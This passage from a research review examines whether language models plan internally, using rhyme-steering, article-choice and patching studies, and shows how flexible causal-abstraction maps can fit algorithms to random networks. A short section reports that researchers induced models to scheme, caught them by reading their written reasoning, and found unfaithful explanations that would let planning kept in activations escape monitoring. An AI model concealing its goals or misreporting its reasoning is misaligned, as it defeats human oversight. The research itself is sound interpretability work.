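In the carrot couplet, the model represented at least two candidate rhymes at once, "rabbit" and "habit", as a search would. But Lindsey and colleagues describe no mechanism that compares them. Later studies have mostly examined the simpler question of whether a model prepares for its rhyme at all.

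### Two conditions for planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning that a model does not write out. A representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token (forward planning). It must also cause the model to produce a context that suits that word or concept (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) is slightly stricter, requiring the representation to influence all the tokens that lead up to the planned one.

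The second condition rules out some cases that meet the first. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would write the token in between, "is", whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin does not affect the choice of that token.

Decoding a future word from the activations establishes neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict 6, 8 and 10 from the model's activations at 4, even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

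*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) nevertheless infers planning from this kind of evidence. In a task where models generate random samples, it uses their activations to predict tokens they have not yet produced. For one model, the share of variance explained approached 100% as earlier outputs accumulated in the context. The paper interprets this as growing adherence to a plan, but the share would also rise if the outputs simply became more regular.

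Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models use the information that a probe can decode. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear. The probe's F1 score for Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) was between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in almost every layer. The researchers then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

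The models may have drawn on the same information at other tokens, which the patching did not change. But the sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", though that description fits many other animals.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The shortest test of backward planning uses a single word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen used 458 such descriptions, which Claude 4 Sonnet generated and they checked by hand. The correct article is "a" in 353 of them, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. For this reason, they scored the two articles separately.

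They tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes. All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never wrote "an". The model with 4 billion did better, the one with 8 billion did better still, and the one with 14 billion wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

The small models failed even though they had the answer. In a similar task, the model is given a sentence with the number of animals there were and the number that went away, and has to continue with "is" or "are" and the number that remain. Small models worked out the number correctly but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

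Features for the planned noun were active before the article. Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero in sentences where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five in sentences where it had failed. Zeroing them made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither had much effect on sentences that needed "a", which a model can get right by default. Boosting also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Boosting random features did not help.

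The "accountant" features act mostly through intermediate features that promote one article or the other, rather than by directly raising the score of "an". When the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as good.

Hanna and Ameisen found the same pattern in "there is 1 dog", which is much less plausible as a single unit than "an accountant". They use this to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and plans nothing. The ability is inconsistent, however. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Few features for the planned noun were active, and changing them had little effect.

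### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models show little sign of planning when they start the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The models copy the rhyme sound from there and use it to choose the last word.

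Steering the features for that sound at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, so the models met the first condition. In the larger models, about 40% of the steered lines ended in the new rhyme. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had the model finish each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words written under steering had done little to make that rhyme more likely.

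The 14-billion-parameter model showed a few exceptions. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active a little early and led to a whole phrase, such as "in the night".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding

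1.5 × (average activation for rhyme 2 − average activation for rhyme 1)

at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model they used whichever layer and position worked best. Except in the weakest rhymers, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. In one of their examples, Gemma2 9B changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

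Maar and colleagues test for backward planning by removing the first line. A model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" received only "And stood for years, enduring every" and had to supply the last word. If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should supply a word with the right sound more often than chance. All 23 models did, and lines written under steering gave similar results for the new rhyme. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters.

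They found evidence for it in question answering too. When they steered models from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart", all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. In a harder test, they asked Gemma3 27B how many of 7 keys were left after 4 were lost, and steered it towards an answer of 1. It then began its answer with "is" 93% of the time and gave 1 as the answer 58% of the time. When they instead wrote "is" into its answer without steering, it never answered 1. The steering therefore changed something about the planned number as well as the verb.

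In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to find where models keep information about the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the final word of the couplet clearly better than a probe at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

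They then patched activations between pairs of prompts. In one pair, a woman feels "a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. Both prompts also include the first words of the second line, "and hoped that". The table shows how often patching all layers at one position switched the rhyme to the other prompt's.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
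|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that this information moves from the last word to the line break. In early layers, only changes at the last word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, that effect dropped sharply and changes at the line break began to work. They were most effective at layer 33, where they redirected 63% of the rhymes (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for a single pair ranged from 40% to 90%.

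Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 move most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Changing any one of them had no measurable effect. When Ma and Rui changed what all five carried, they redirected 57% of the rhymes, which is 90% of the peak rate. Changing five random heads redirected none.

### Where the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues report that planning is universal, Hanna and Ameisen report that it is weak in couplets, and Ma and Rui report that it is tied to the line break in only one model. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups count different things as evidence.

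Steering at the line break is better evidence of forward planning than steering at the last word of the first line, because the model has to have moved the rhyme information to the line break for later use. Maar and colleagues accept steering at the last word as evidence, but replacing the activations at "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as changing the prompt. A model that improvised its whole second line, and looked back for the rhyme only when it reached the end, would follow that change too.

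The two studies agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui also repeated their experiment with steering instead of patching and got the same pattern in their three largest models. The difference therefore comes from the models, not the methods, although nobody has explained why these two models differ from the others. Gemma3 27B does not depend on the line break alone. It still planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to only the line break or only the last word, and it failed only when they blocked both.

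The dispute about backward planning is harder to settle, because both groups tested Qwen-3 models and got different results. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two lines. The steering alone could produce the rhyme in either line, which might hide a small contribution from the words. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, so their test is more sensitive, but it is also easier to pass. A line can score well if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "in the" prepares for "night". A line about darkness could also score well because it is likely to end in "night" whatever the model planned.

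Most of the open models probably adapt the later part of a line to a rhyme, and few build the whole line around it. Both groups' findings from inside the models suggest this. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme to two attention heads, which restored 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line while the model writes the second, but they usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of that second line. The late copying in Qwen-3 is similar.

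Ma and Rui supply the start of the second line in their prompts and score only its last word, so their results do not address this question. The results do show that Gemma-3-27B meets the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions at the line break, but evidence for the second has to come from Maar and colleagues' tests of the same model.

The open models also seem to represent the sound of a rhyme more strongly than any particular word, whereas Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit". When Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma models between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they could change the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for specific words needs a larger model.

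### Planning without search

None of the definitions of planning in these studies requires a model to consider alternatives. A short program could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by storing the word "accountant", looking up its article and writing "an accountant". Deleting the stored word would change both the article and the noun. But the program has only one candidate and never evaluates it, so it has a plan but doesn't search, like a lookup table with the row "go to B, then to G".

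When a model copies the sound of a rhyme to the line break, that sound constrains the last word. Copying the sound is not itself a search, although a network could use it to search by listing words that fit and comparing the lines they would allow.

Haiku comes closer because it had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", and had to favour one before the end of the line. Both lines can begin "His hunger was", but the next word is "like" if the line ends in "rabbit" and "a" if it ends in "habit", so by then one candidate had more influence than the other.

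This would be a search only if the stronger candidate were stronger because the model had evaluated where it leads. A simpler explanation is that the first line mentions a carrot, which people associate with rabbits, and a similar association in the model could make "rabbit" stronger than "habit" without any evaluation of the lines that might end in either word. By the definitions used for the Sokoban network, that would be a heuristic.

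The experiment with "green" is also evidence against evaluation. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so a model that checked its candidates against the rhyme should have rejected it, but Haiku wrote a line leading to it. This is not conclusive, because the injection may have been strong enough to overpower a check that normally works. However, when researchers stopped imposing a bad plan on the Sokoban network, it usually switched to a better one, and nobody has reported a similar recovery in a poem.

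Researchers could weaken "rabbit" at the line break and measure whether "habit" becomes stronger there. If it does, the candidates compete, as paths do in the Sokoban network. To find out what the competition depends on, researchers could inject each candidate in turn, let the model write many lines towards it and score how well those lines read. They could then check, over many couplets, whether the model's initial ranking of the candidates matches those scores more closely than it matches simple association with the first line. If it does, the model has some estimate of how each line will turn out before it writes any of them.

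### Search written out as text

Reasoning models generate long text before they answer, and some of it looks like search. Given the map with towns A and B, such a model might generate text stating that the route through A costs 6 and the route through B costs 4, so B is better. This text contains two candidates, a score for each and a comparison. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when its representations are part of the model's output and implicit when they are hidden activations.

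Whether explicit search counts as internal depends on where one draws the system's boundary. It is internal to the system made up of the network and the text it writes and reads back, since nothing outside that system generates the routes or chooses between them. It is not internal to a forward pass, because no single pass has to hold both totals and compare them. Ma and Sojoudi's proofs about depth-first search concern a network combined with its text, where the written trace serves as memory. Since Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimiser" to a whole trained model, it seems reasonable to include the text when the model normally runs that way, though evidence of search in the text is not evidence of search in the activations.

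The distinction matters for monitoring models. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have induced models to scheme (work towards secret goals) and have caught them by reading their written reasoning. That method would miss planning that stays in the activations.

Written reasoning is useful evidence only if it describes or produces the computation that determines the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case where it did neither. When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answered 95. Internally, one pathway estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

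That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have caused it. Reasoning written before the answer could, but the model may already have decided by then. Maar and colleagues point to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues interpret this as the same kind of planning as in the couplets, where the model represents the answer in advance and that representation shapes the steps leading to it. If so, a written comparison of two options would not be a search, because the model would have chosen between them before writing it.

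Researchers can test a written search in the same way as the route planner, by changing a total. Suppose they replace the 4 with a 7 in the text and let the model continue. If it now chooses A, the written total controls the choice. If it still chooses B, it may have decided beforehand or noticed the error and recalculated. The rest of the text might show a correction, but the model could also make one in its activations, which researchers would then need to examine as well.

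### Newer models and agents

Haiku dates from 2024, and the largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, so newer systems may do more than these results show. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* studies Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from 2026. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions show Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word.

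By itself, such a description is evidence only that the information can be decoded from the activation, and even this evidence is weakened because the describer can also complete a rhyme. If the activation held only the carrot and the sound of "grab it", a capable describer might supply "rabbit" on its own. The suppression and injection experiments on Haiku are stronger evidence because they changed what the model wrote.

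Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why newer models might plan more. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each word of someone else's text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make it harder to predict "accountant" next. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from the wrong article, so it benefits more from planning. Maar and colleagues also found that models with instruction training generally scored higher on their planning measures than the same models without it.

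Many newer models act as agents, which run commands and pursue a task over many steps. Their behaviour can be strongly goal-directed without revealing how they choose their actions. For example, an agent that keeps changing a program until it passes its tests may be searching in its activations, comparing several changes within a forward pass. It could also behave this way without that internal search, by writing out the changes and comparing them in text, or by trying familiar fixes one at a time and discarding those that fail the tests.

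To tell them apart, researchers would have to trace an action back through the model, as Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit". An agent's aim seldom produces a single word that reveals it, so Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a direction in the activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. They report that few researchers have tried this so far.

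## Random networks: algorithms supplied by the method of analysis

With a flexible enough method of analysis, researchers can match an algorithm to a network with random weights that cannot do the task. A network can therefore pass a test of its internals trivially, just as a bottle cap meets some results-based definitions of optimisation without optimising anything.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

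These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if researchers can map its activations to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have the same effect.

The two-route planner has two such variables, the totals T_A and T_B. It goes to B if T_A is larger and to A otherwise. The totals are 6 and 4 on the original map, and 3 and 4 on the map where the road from A to G adds less to T_A. An interchange intervention runs the planner on the original map but replaces T_A with its value from the other map. The totals are then 3 and 4, and the planner goes to A instead of B.

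To test a network, researchers run it on both maps, copy the activations they matched to T_A from the second run into the first, and check whether the network then chooses A, as the algorithm does. They repeat this for many pairs of maps and for T_B. The share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that activation patching can serve as this kind of swap, and that researchers accept approximate agreement for large networks.

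A variable is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations h into a new list of numbers φ(h). They swap part of that list and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. The map is normally a rotation, a simple kind of linear function.

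Even perfect agreement does not show that the network computes the variables. Suppose a network's hidden layer only copies the four road costs, and its output neuron adds the costs for A and subtracts those for B, as the single-sum program did. Researchers could map T_A to the two copied costs for the route through A. Replacing 1 and 5 with 1 and 2 then changes the sum from 2 to −1, so the network switches to A, as the planner does. The two agree for every pair of maps, but no neuron holds a route's total, which is calculated only in the researchers' mapping. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network a variable is represented.

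### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that agreement is always available if φ can be any reversible function. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
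- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Researchers can then match the network perfectly to any algorithm that solves the same task. The planner, the lookup table and the single sum would all fit the same route-finding network.

The proof works because φ can produce the algorithm's answers itself. Each layer gives different inputs different activations, so φ can identify the input and encode it in every number on its list. After a swap, the list identifies both the original map and the map that supplied T_A. φ⁻¹ can use these to look up the planner's answer, "go to A", and return any activations that make the remaining layers output "A". Those layers only need to be able to give either answer.

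The theorem proves that such a map exists, not that gradient descent can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their first task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received four short lists of numbers and had to evaluate

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. Agreement with this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a non-linear map, which was itself a neural network. However, the most flexible map also reached over 80% agreement on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

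Training did not find an accurate map of any kind for an algorithm that copies x₁ and computes the rest in one step; accuracy stayed near 50%. A non-linear map could exceed 99% on its training data when it had only 1,000 examples to fit, so its limited capacity was probably the obstacle.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi then gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with about 100% accuracy. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learned the task.

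These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. This is possible because accuracy is measured on runs with a swap, where φ⁻¹ can supply the answer.

### Many explanations of one small network

The problem can also arise without very flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for the possible explanations to be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

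The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

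As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

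The counts include cases where the same algorithm fits in different places, so they overstate how much the explanations differ about what the network computes. Someone looking for search could accept thousands of explanations if they all included a comparison of candidates. But the planner and the single sum show that explanations can differ on whether the network compares candidates at all.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since it may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. That is reasonable for familiar inputs, but people want to know about mesa-optimisers largely to forecast behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where explanations that agree on every tested input can lead to different forecasts. For example, the planner and the table with 625 rows differ as soon as a road costs 6. Choosing the simplest explanation does not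 solve this problem either because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account.

### Simple maps and planted algorithms

One remedy is to choose a simple kind of map in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps of bounded size. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress, which began around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every step, even before training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also compute part of the answer.

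A stronger check is to train a network to use a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used the task "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each of P, Q and R is an equality between two lists. A network can compute this as written or as "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the first version and another to hold those of the second, then tried to match both algorithms to each network with linear maps.

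| Planted algorithm | Accuracy for planted algorithm | Accuracy for the other |
|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 100% | about 75% |
| Q and (P or R) | about 100% | about 65% |

With non-linear maps, the differences almost disappeared. Simple maps can therefore distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one, at least when the right one is easy to read. Here it was very easy, because training had forced the intermediate results into neurons that the researchers chose. An algorithm that a network develops by itself may take another form. Testing methods on MesaNet's built-in solver has the same limitation.

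Linear maps don't rule out false matches either, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. In a simplified version of their argument, a number g is −1 if a sentence's subject is a man and 1 if it is a woman. Another number n makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. The network never uses g to choose the verb. For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1.

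Suppose a network represents gender as g and number as n, and both are −1 for a sentence about one man. A linear map can rewrite these as g and n − g, which are −1 and 0. If a researcher swaps in g = 1 from a sentence about a woman and leaves n − g at 0, converting back gives n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The network then seems to follow the rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones. In experiments on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, maps only slightly more flexible than rotations found strong effects for this absurd rule.

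The method of analysis can also create the illusion that a network uses a plausible algorithm. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1 8B stores a carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 carries a 1 and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 91 to 81. They could not find a carry that worked this way using rotations, but they could using slightly more flexible maps.

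Two further checks suggested that this match was false. Removing the two directions the map had found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model does not need them. The geometry was also wrong, because one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For subject-verb number agreement, a genuine feature, the two directions could coincide.

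### Baselines, new inputs and weights

Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights shows how much of a score the map can produce on its own. Untrained models scored 100% on the Pythia task, so a perfect score for a trained model is no evidence that it uses the algorithm. Jenner and colleagues' chess probe looks much better by this standard, because it did far worse on a random network than on Leela.

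A random network is a weak comparison for parasite features because it probably lacks the orderly directions that a trained network uses to control its outputs. Researchers can cover this case by trying to match a wrong algorithm to the trained network. If the rule about men and women fits as well as a sensible rule, a high score means little. It is hard to choose wrong algorithms that are close enough to the right one. A researcher who claims that a network compares two route totals should test the single sum as well as an absurd rule.

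Testing on new inputs can reveal maps that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still gave a perfect match with non-linear maps and a fairly good one with linear maps. But the 80% scores on random networks in the equality task were measured on new examples, so a map can generalise and still be misleading. Testing on new road maps would not distinguish the single-sum network from the planner either, because the two match under every swap.

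It is visible in the network's weights, though, because they connect the four costs directly to one neuron. Researchers read the Sokoban network's algorithm from its weights in this way. This method needs no trained map, but it takes a lot of work even for a small network and can leave parts of the network unexplained.

### Searches that a strict test would miss

Restrictions on maps can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a network stores both route totals in one number,

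100 T_A + T_B,

which is 604 on the original map. Later layers separate the totals, compare them and choose a route, so the network does search. A linear map can rescale 604 but cannot exchange the 6 for a 3 and leave the 4 alone. A researcher limited to linear maps would find no separate totals in that layer, while a non-linear map that split the number would find both.

Real networks may raise the same difficulty. The results for Llama do not rule out that it encodes the carried 1 non-linearly. In the task with P, Q and R, the last two layers' linear match to "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" improved early in training and then declined, while the non-linear match stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may have moved from a simple encoding to a more complicated one. Their evidence cannot confirm this, because non-linear maps often scored above 80% on untrained networks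 too.

A strict test can also miss a search if it covers too few parts of the network. In the Sokoban network, researchers found no competing plans with linear probes but later found them in single channels.

Sutter and colleagues recommend trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, while checking carefully for parasite features. Researchers could increase the flexibility in small steps and repeat the random-network and wrong-algorithm comparisons at each one. A match is evidence of search only while the proposed search fits clearly better than its rivals. A map flexible enough to fit them all can't show whether the network searches. Failing to find search with simpler maps is evidence only about the encodings those maps can read.
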